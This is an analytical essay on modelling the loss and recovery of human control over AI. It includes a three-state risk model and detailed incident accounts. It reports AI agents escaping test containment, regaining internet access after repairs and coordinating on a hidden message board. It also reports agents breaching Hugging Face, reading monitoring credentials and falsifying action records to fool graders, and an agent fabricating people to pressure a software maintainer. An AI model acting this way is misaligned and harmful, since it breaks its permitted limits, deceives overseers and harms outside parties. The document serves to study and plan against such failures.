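# Planning when human control over AI can be lost and regained

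## What human influence over an AI system is, and how to model it over time

People's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system can weaken slowly as an organisation comes to depend on the system, fail suddenly in an incident, return once engineers step in, or disappear for good. Planning under changing control means accounting for these possibilities in current decisions, such as how much to spend on safety this year, which emergency arrangements to set up, and which powers of intervention to write into law. It draws on AI safety research, control engineering (the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots) and decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Allowing for losses of control that people later reverse considerably changes the calculations behind these decisions, although much public discussion treats loss of control as a single, permanent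 event.

### Influence, control and whose they are

Influence is the degree to which people's decisions change what AI systems do or how companies develop them. Control is influence strong enough to direct, correct or stop a given AI system in time to matter. For example, an engineer who can't switch off a server until tomorrow morning has some influence over a program on it that is moving money tonight, but no control over that program.

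Influence over an AI system always belongs to particular people or organizations. The system's operator, such as an airline with a customer-service chatbot, can change the chatbot's instructions or take it off the website, but usually cannot retrain the underlying model. The company that developed the model can retrain it and withdraw access to it, unless it has already published the weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can copy and run). A government can order both of them to act if it finds out in time and has the legal power. The public can exert influence through elections, purchases and lawsuits, but these are slow. Any of these parties can gain influence while another loses it, so the claim that "humans are still in control" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

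It also leaves out what they control. A company may be able to stop all its running models within minutes yet have almost no influence over how fast the rest of the industry builds more capable ones. An international agreement might slow the whole industry without giving anyone the means to halt one misbehaving system.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery driver who steals a loaded truck. The driver has full control of the truck, while the firm has lost control of its deliveries. They add that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense, and that many parties can lose control together. By late 2025, three companies held about 88% of the enterprise market for access to large language models, so a failure at one of them could affect many businesses at once.

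*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. It distinguishes control from alignment, where a system is aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. On this account, robust alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safeguards may hold a misaligned system in check. Control can therefore be lost and regained without any change in the AI system, as safeguards lapse and people repair them.

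Safety engineers reach a similar conclusion by a different method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) borrows a method from safety-critical industries that treats an organisation and its machines as one structure, made up of a controller that makes decisions, actuators that carry them out, sensors that report back, and the process under control. Accidents happen when the whole structure drifts outside its safety limits. This can happen even when every component works as intended, for example when an alert reaches the right person six hours late.

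### What counts as losing control

A standard definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that world leaders called for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". This excludes cases where thieves copy a model and run it for their own ends, because the thieves control the copy even though the developer does not. It also excludes episodes that people end quickly and easily.

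The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. This test and the newer one, based on cost and impossibility, can give different results. Whether a path is clear depends on what people can see at the time, while cost and impossibility are facts about the situation that the people in it may not know. A loss might therefore meet the older test in its first week but fail the newer one, because it turns out to have been easy to reverse once somebody finds the remedy.

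For planning, the most useful part of the newer wording is the gap between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, makes that gap the foundation of its taxonomy. A recoverable loss is one that people can still reverse, perhaps at high cost, and a permanent loss is one that no available action can reverse. Permanent loss need not mean extinction. The paper's examples range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and what they share is that they last indefinitely. (Other schemes grade losses by severity and persistence, which matters mainly for emergency plans.)

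Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine control, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Somebody may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may be an unintended result of training. In passive loss, people stop exercising control. They hand important decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, or they trust the results so much that they stop checking, and nobody requires them to check. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives the fuller account of passive loss, linking it to automation bias, people's tendency to rely complacently on a machine's recommendations, and to competition, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like to keep up with rivals. Bengio and colleagues confine the 2026 chapter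 to active loss and discuss some scenarios similar to passive loss under human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions another route that fits neither category well, in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

Active and passive loss differ in what recovery would take. After a passive loss, the off switch still works, but people may lack the staff, skill or will to manage without the system. After an active loss, the system may resist correction.

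Experts disagree about how likely active loss is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Uuk and colleagues assessed the experimental evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, how much of the property it covered, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence, not a probability. For one property, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), they judged the evidence closer to implausible. No study scored well on whether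 its result would hold outside the laboratory, and for the most dangerous properties it may never be possible to test this responsibly. The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is a weak guide to systems in use at the end of 2026.

### Partial loss as an ordinary event

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think the usual definitions are wrong to start with the AI system. To have control in their sense, a person or organisation must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans. The goals of its parts must also fit together reasonably well. When any of these conditions fails, it loses some control, whether or not an AI system gains any.

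On this view people lose control all the time, and they often get it back. A truck driver skids on a wet road, recovers, slows down and arrives safely. If the truck ends up in a ditch, the firm can send another, so losing control of the vehicle need not mean losing control of the business. An example involving AI is the passive and recoverable loss, in the terms above, at the fintech company Klarna, which gave an AI assistant about two-thirds of its customer-service chats and cut back its workforce. Service on unusual cases got worse, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began hiring again.

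Chin and colleagues conclude that organisations should aim to absorb partial failures, since they cannot prevent all of them. They recommend introducing AI systems gradually and reversibly, with a fallback ready in case an organisation has to withdraw them. They recognise that some losses are too large to absorb. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. They also accept that, at the scale of humanity, many small and individually sensible acts of delegation could add up to something irreversible.

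Much of the disagreement with Bengio and colleagues is about what "loss of control" should cover. Chin and colleagues count a missed train as a loss of control, which makes their concept too broad to pick out the dangerous cases. Their everyday examples also make recovery look too likely, because a skidding truck does not resist its driver, and a company that regrets using an AI assistant can hire people again. But a definition limited to near-irreversible cases leaves out smaller losses that people reversed, as well as those that began small and got worse. A planner needs to track both small and near-irreversible losses, and how often the small ones become near-irreversible.

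### Putting a number on influence

If people can lose part of their control, it should be possible to say how much they have left. Heitzig and Potham proposed a metric for this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and refined it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They aim to give AI systems an objective that protects human power, but the metric can also be used on its own to estimate how much a person can bring about.

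The calculation starts with a list of possible goals, each a set of conditions that somebody might want the world to meet. The list must be broad enough that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the person actually wants, which Heitzig and Potham count as an advantage because human goals change and are hard to infer. For each goal, one estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they had that goal. The estimate accounts for people making mistakes and overlooking options, and for the effects of what other people and the AI system do. Each step of delay lowers the figure a little.

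To get a single number, square each of these probabilities, add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2:

power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The unit is the bit, which here means one free choice between two certain outcomes. Somebody who can attain either of two goals for sure has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and somebody with four such goals has 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that a person can reliably bring about. (The general formula allows other exponents above 1; Heitzig and Potham favour 2.) Suppose a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of results. They can reach each of the four outcomes with probability ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. On this measure, they have no more power than somebody with a single certain outcome and no choice.

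The formula then combines the individual scores into a total for the whole population, giving the most weight to the people with the least power. Adding an infinitely powerful person doesn't change the total. One parameter sets how much extra weight the least powerful get. When it is 2, if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain to three others who start with 1 bit each can make up for the loss. The last step combines these totals across future moments and possible futures, and it lowers the score of futures in which power is uneven over time or uncertain. So the metric also scores each influence path, meaning how influence rises and falls over time in one possible future.

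The metric is an awkward measure of control over AI because it covers people's general power to get things done, and control over an AI system is only one source of that power. In a toy case from Heitzig and Potham, an AI system with their objective can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working, but in most versions of the case it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently remove help that people rely on. People then score higher on the metric even though they have lost the ability to destroy the system. Many readers will consider such effects undesirable, but Heitzig and Potham are not sure that they are.

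The score depends on the list of goals and on models of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient errors in these could amount to wishful thinking. Their 2026 paper relies on proofs and toy cases, and tests on large problems and with real people have yet to be done.

### A model with three states

For planning, it is often enough to replace the scale with three states, or conditions the world can be in, which are control, recoverable loss and permanent loss. A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another within a given period, here a year. An expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and permanent loss destroys it.

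Suppose a year that begins with people in control has a 0.10 probability of ending in a recoverable loss of control and a 0.01 probability of ending in a permanent one. The loss rate is the total, 0.11. In a year that begins with a recoverable loss, people regain control with probability 0.50 (the recovery rate), the loss becomes permanent with probability 0.10, and otherwise it stays recoverable. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

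How long does control last, on average, before permanent loss? Write C for the expected number of years starting from control, and R for the expected number starting from a recoverable loss. One year passes whatever happens, and then the count begins again from wherever that year has led:

C = 1 + 0.89C + 0.10R

R = 1 + 0.50C + 0.40R

The equations have no term for permanent loss because the count stops there. The equation for R rearranges to R = (1 + 0.50C) / 0.60. Substituting that into the equation for C gives C = 43.75, or about 44 years, and R is about 38.

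Changing only the treatment of recovery greatly changes the expected time until permanent loss. If a planner counts every loss as permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 0.11 in every year of control, and the expected time is 1 / 0.11, or about 9 years. At the other extreme, if recoverable losses never become permanent, the 0.10 chance that they would is added to the chance of waiting another year. A recoverable loss then lasts 2 years on average and always ends in control, so R = 2 + C, and the equation for C gives 120 years.

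| Treatment of recoverable losses | Expected years to permanent loss | Chance of permanent loss within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every loss counts as permanent | 9 | 69% |
| People reverse some, others become permanent | 44 | 19% |
| None ever becomes permanent | 120 | 8% |

The chance of losing control in a given year of control is the same in all three rows. Two planners could agree about how often people will lose control of AI systems and still differ by a factor of 13 on how long humanity has, because they assume different things about what happens after control is lost. The same point would hold with other figures, though the size of the gap would change.

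The model also gives some indication of where effort would help most. A recoverable loss eventually becomes permanent with probability 0.10 / 0.60, or one in six. Each year of control therefore carries a 0.01 risk of immediate permanent loss and a further risk of about 0.017 of a recoverable loss that later becomes permanent. More than 60% of permanent losses begin as recoverable ones. Halving the direct risk raises the expected time before permanent loss from 44 years to 54, whereas halving the yearly chance that a recoverable loss becomes permanent raises it to 62. Different numbers could easily reverse this order.

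The average can mislead because a minority of very long runs raises it. In the middle row it is 44 years, but permanent loss comes within 30 years in about half of all possible futures. The model also has cruder faults. Its rates never change, although more capable AI systems might raise the loss rate and practice might raise the recovery rate. Past episodes don't affect the rates either, so a fifth recovery is as easy as a first. The model also assumes that people know which state they are in and that a single party holds control. Replacing the invented numbers would require records of real episodes that show who lost control of what, when they noticed, and how long they took to regain it.

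## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: control lost and regained more than once

The most detailed public record of such an episode covers an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from agents running an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

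Most of the known dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which is the company's account of its own failure. Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have also described the intrusion, but OpenAI's report is almost the only source on what people inside the company knew in the weeks before it.

### Early signs, and a repair that held for two days

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unsanctioned message board. By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access, but this led to no wider response.

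A month later, on 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the May observation and this alert as the main missed warnings. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it goes further and says they "should have".

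An outage finally prompted a response. The agents were so active that the shared service went down late on 4 July, and responders investigating the next day found unauthorised accounts and other evidence of the compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The people leading this repair did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it on 27 June. They fixed the faults they knew of, and the rebuild wiped the board as a side effect. Three attempts to reach the internet failed later on 6 July, so the repair worked for a while. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet again. By that evening agents had set up a new message board.

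### Two companies, one intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, locked the intruders out and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

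Hugging Face's recovery also depended on which AI tools it could use. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran a model with published weights on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own agents were still running and had turned back to its internal network on 13 July. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

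On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange, which he took from a talk OpenAI gave in August, as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained the attack.

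Shutting everything down took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the experimental model's family had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

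### How large it was, and how it ended

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best estimate of the incident's scale. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. People had previously assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public estimate was therefore too low by a factor of several hundred for more than a month after the disclosure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most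 never used the board.

A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access. These included the runs of every agent that Wijk and colleagues had identified as a central coordinator. The researchers could not find out why the runs ended, so part of the recovery from the attack may have been luck.

Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions left out OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the later attack on its own network. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the team says it flagged anything important that was removed. Because the transcripts were long and numerous, the team left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The team's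 counts are good enough to establish the order of magnitude. A more important limit for planning is that the team had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI could have acted sooner.

### Three detection lags from one incident

Detection lag is the time between a loss of control and the moment the people responsible recognise it. In this incident it has at least three values, depending on which loss it is measured from.

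Agents first got onto the internet against OpenAI's rules on 26 May, 54 days before the alert of 19 July. Somebody noticed almost immediately, so the 54 days mostly measure how long the knowledge took to reach people who would act on it. That period also includes a couple of days in early July when a repair shut the agents in again.

The lag is 11 days if counted from 8 July. This is the cleanest of the three measures because it covers one unbroken loss of control, from its start to the alert that ended it. The lag is 8 days if counted from 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. That is how long OpenAI's agents were harming, or in a position to harm, an outside company before OpenAI began tracing them. OpenAI took one more day to link the agents to Hugging Face. Hugging Face took about two days from the first break-in to cut off access.

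OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have cut the 11 days to a little over two at most. The claim is plausible, but the test favored the monitors because OpenAI had already tuned them on the same incident.

### A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month, which it described in its *Incident Report*. AISI had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but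 the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no containment failed, but it had not expected them to use that access on outsiders. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about unusual outgoing data, and within about an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July and so had gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had built nothing to monitor the test itself. The institute accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that in several cases the safety margin depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

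Unlike the OpenAI case, the AISI case includes the total number of runs, which is needed to estimate a loss rate. These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The overall average of 8% describes none of the models well. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

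After the UK case, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers, including when a test should stop and how quickly testers and developers should tell each other about incidents.

### The September incident and the second pause

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident, and Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold. Before the incident, automated monitors had read models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the evaluations that went wrong. By late August, OpenAI required such monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also had to pause any activity that triggered one of the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

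On 20 September, an agent in a training run, working on a search task that was supposed to be offline, asked a public chatbot on the internet for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run.) An automatic stop should have ended the run but did not trigger, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

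A fuller account in the Romanian press, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, says the alert came about 15 minutes after the agent made contact and a human reviewer looked at it three minutes later. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other cases of agents reaching outside services. Its monitors had rated some of them as less serious than they were. OpenAI had also mistaken some successful attempts to reach outside services for failures because the agent had not found the information it was after. OpenAI added a second, independent layer of blocking and began extending its monitoring to this kind of traffic.

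| Episode | From the loss to the alert | From the alert to the first stops | Share of the delay before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 8 July | 11 days | 5½ hours | 98% |
| AISI, from 25 July | up to 3 days | within about 1 hour | up to 99% |
| OpenAI, 20 September | 15 minutes | 2½ hours | 9% |

Between July and September, OpenAI's detection lag fell from days to minutes, but the time people took to act on the alert only halved. This is thin evidence because it compares just one case from each month, and a single agent contacting a chatbot may be easier to catch than what happened in July. Still, the September delay of two and a half hours was five times what the August rule allowed for the most severe alerts, and nearly all of it came after a person had started looking.

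Mediafax also reports a slower case, which an earlier review of OpenAI's models' activity uncovered. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical-services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, by coincidence also 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

### What a model has to represent

The three-state model (control, recoverable loss and permanent loss) assumes that people always know which state they are in. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its evaluations because it thought the repair had worked, and the agents escaped again within a day. A better model would track both the actual state and the state people believe they are in, because people act on what they believe. False beliefs recur throughout the record. On 17 July OpenAI thought it might be a victim of the attack, on 23 July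 staff wrongly reported a complete shutdown, and before 20 September the company mistook some successful escapes for failed ones.

A false belief that control is intact matters because recovery hardly begins until somebody recognises the loss. Suppose that each day of lost control carries a 1% chance of the loss becoming permanent (an invented figure). The July episode lasted 11.7 days from the renewed access to the first stops, so the risk would be about 11%. Halving the detection lag would cut that to about 6%, while halving the response time after the alert would barely change it. For an episode as short as September's, the risk would be about 0.1%, almost all of it from the time taken to respond.

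An alert is a useful detection only if it leads to action. People at OpenAI saw something wrong on at least four occasions before they understood the incident (around 26 May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July). The first two changed nothing, the third led to a partial repair, and only the last led them to stop the runs. A model that includes the probability of an alert but assumes that action follows would have put the end of this incident in May or June.

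The evidence behind an alert may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, but OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The falsifications were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated grader, not people. Wijk and colleagues warn that more elaborate falsifications would have been harder to spot, so their figure is better read as a minimum.

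The planning model also has to specify who has control. From 13 to 19 July, Hugging Face had recovered but OpenAI had not. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not know that it needed to. A single variable for "human control" has no sensible value for that week. It would also leave out how much the outcome depended on outsiders with no authority over the agents, such as Hugging Face's security staff or the volunteer maintainer in the UK case.

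The incident also contradicts the simple model's assumption of fixed rates. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the old one existed. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model came across material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. One loss of control made the next more likely, even after an apparent recovery. Loss of control also spread from agent to agent. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Someone who multiplied a small risk per agent by the number of agents, as if each acted alone, would expect minor incidents at a steady rate and badly underestimate the chance of 700 agents attacking at once.

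### Test failures and permanent loss

All of this happened in tests with safeguards deliberately off, and people ended every episode. OpenAI calls the July incident "an outlier scenario" that required several unlucky conditions at once, and some evidence supports this. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The July figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often people would lose control of consumer products.

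The description of the incident as "contained" is harder to defend, because OpenAI's containment failed and another company stopped the agents at its own expense. The outlier explanation accounts for the size of the July incident but not for the September one, which involved a training run and a search task and came after two months of hardening. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically. Companies will also keep testing their most capable models with safeguards off to find out what the models can do, so conditions that are unusual for customers are routine for developers.

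The objection is right about permanent loss. None of these episodes meets the standard of Bengio and colleagues, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Once its staff decided to stop the agents, they succeeded, though finding the last copy took ten days. The episodes therefore include no example of a system resisting correction and provide no basis for estimating how often a recoverable loss becomes permanent. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials suggests one way this could happen, with agents disabling the means of detecting them, but doesn't indicate how likely it is.

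More incidents of the same kind would not fill that gap. People regained control in every case on the list because a case is listed only if somebody notices it and survives to report it. The recovery rate in such a record will be close to 100%, whatever the true risk. The same selection affects the measured detection lags, since a loss that nobody has found yet has no lag to measure. The Australian case would still be missing if OpenAI had not searched its old records.

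## The argument for planning around a point of no return

Incident reports give little evidence of how a permanent loss of control would begin. An older argument about AI risk works backwards from such a loss. On this argument, the date that matters for planning is the day people lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover, which might come years before any AI system holds power.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) responded to common career advice that people who expect powerful AI soon should avoid plans that take a long time to produce results. He agreed, but thought people were wrong to count down to the date when AI systems would have political control of the world. He proposed that they count down instead to the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose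 the ability to reduce it much. That could happen well before the milestones that forecasters usually track, such as a doubling of world economic output within four years.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has built an AI agent more capable than any human and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon have their own version, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The takeover may take years, but by this stage nobody can stop it. In the second, no system is superhuman, but many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and capabilities are improving faster than safety techniques. So much money is at stake that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. People wish they had done the research, or built a political movement, when there was less resistance. In the third, AI is good at little except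 persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people worried about AI might fall apart, or get worse at telling what is true.

The company in the isolated-agent example still controls its own system but has lost influence over everyone else's. The other two examples depend on politics and public opinion. Political opposition sometimes collapses, so "no return" is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo supports.

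Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had made a similar point seven months earlier, which Kokotajlo quotes. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord discussed his estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its long-term potential this century. He said he dates such a catastrophe to the last moment when people could have prevented it. If an asteroid is on its way, that might be the last day a deflection programme could succeed, or the last day people could start stockpiling enough food.

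Kokotajlo ends by cautioning that influence may fade over several years rather than disappear in a day, and that the fading may already have begun. Later discussion often left out this caveat.

### Hard and soft points of no return

Kokotajlo's examples include both cases where people cannot act and cases where they will not. Gabriel Alfour, an AI safety writer who favours a pause in AI development, distinguishes the two in *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, an essay published by 25 October 2025. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because economies, armed forces or romantic lives depend on them. Alfour thinks that the soft point will probably come first, that it is about as difficult to reverse as the hard one, and that people who worry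 about AI risk pay it too little attention.

The essay also defines the soft point as the time when people could still turn the systems off in theory but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". A situation can meet one definition but not the other. For example, most voters might want a system shut down while their governments refuse for fear of falling behind a rival. Or a company might want to stop but find that its customers won't let it.

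### GPT-4o as a test case

One reader replied that the soft point had clearly already passed. Another brought up GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT that many people valued for its warmth. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. At the time of the discussion, this looked like a small version of the soft point, because the company had been able to switch the model off but gave in to people who were attached to it.

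Some users were attached to GPT-4o. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts about the model's first shutdown. In more than a third of the posts, users treated it as more than a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion. A petition to keep the model drew more than 20,000 signatures.

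But OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it had built some of what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could use it inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that supporters were still campaigning in October, when OpenAI was about to switch off the oldest version available to developers, though other versions were still running.

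OpenAI lost its willingness to switch off GPT-4o and then regained it, which counts against treating the August reversal as a point of no return. But this is weak evidence about the cases that worry Alfour. OpenAI replaced one chatbot with another and waited until almost everybody had moved, so nobody had to manage without AI. A government that wanted to shut down a whole class of systems would have no substitute to offer. The stakes were also low, because nobody needed GPT-4o gone by a particular date. If the model had been dangerous, a six-month delay might have been too long.

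The campaign's latest demand comes closer to a true point of no return. On 7 October a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o as an archive, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI did this, it could never retire the model again. People would have created the point of no return with a single decision, even though the model has no ability to resist shutdown.

### No return for whom, and by what means

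The strongest objection to Kokotajlo's wording came from a critic in the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The critic agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, like the date of an earthquake, because it exists only relative to a set of possible interventions.

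The critic's example is a falling ball with a mass of 1 kg. The deadline for stopping the ball before it hits the ground depends on the strength of the net used to catch it. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after t seconds its momentum (mass times speed) is 9.8t. A net that can stop a momentum of up to X will work until t = X / 9.8. If X is 9.8, the deadline is one second, and a net twice as strong extends it to two seconds. Nobody can therefore work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

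Ord's asteroid example also has separate deadlines for separate responses. Elsewhere in the interview, he says that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction. With present techniques, the deadline for deflecting such an asteroid has passed before anyone sees it coming, though the deadline for storing food may still be years away.

Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a "we", a group with some influence now who might later have far less. The original post does say this, but it says much less about which actions the group can take, and when the point of no return arrives depends on those actions. A group that can only publish research may run out of time years before a government that can seize data centres does.

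The critic also argued that anyone pessimistic about AI should conclude that most of the loss has already happened. On this view, some chances were lost when OpenAI was founded, and others in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss against the influence people have today, so chances already lost do not count.

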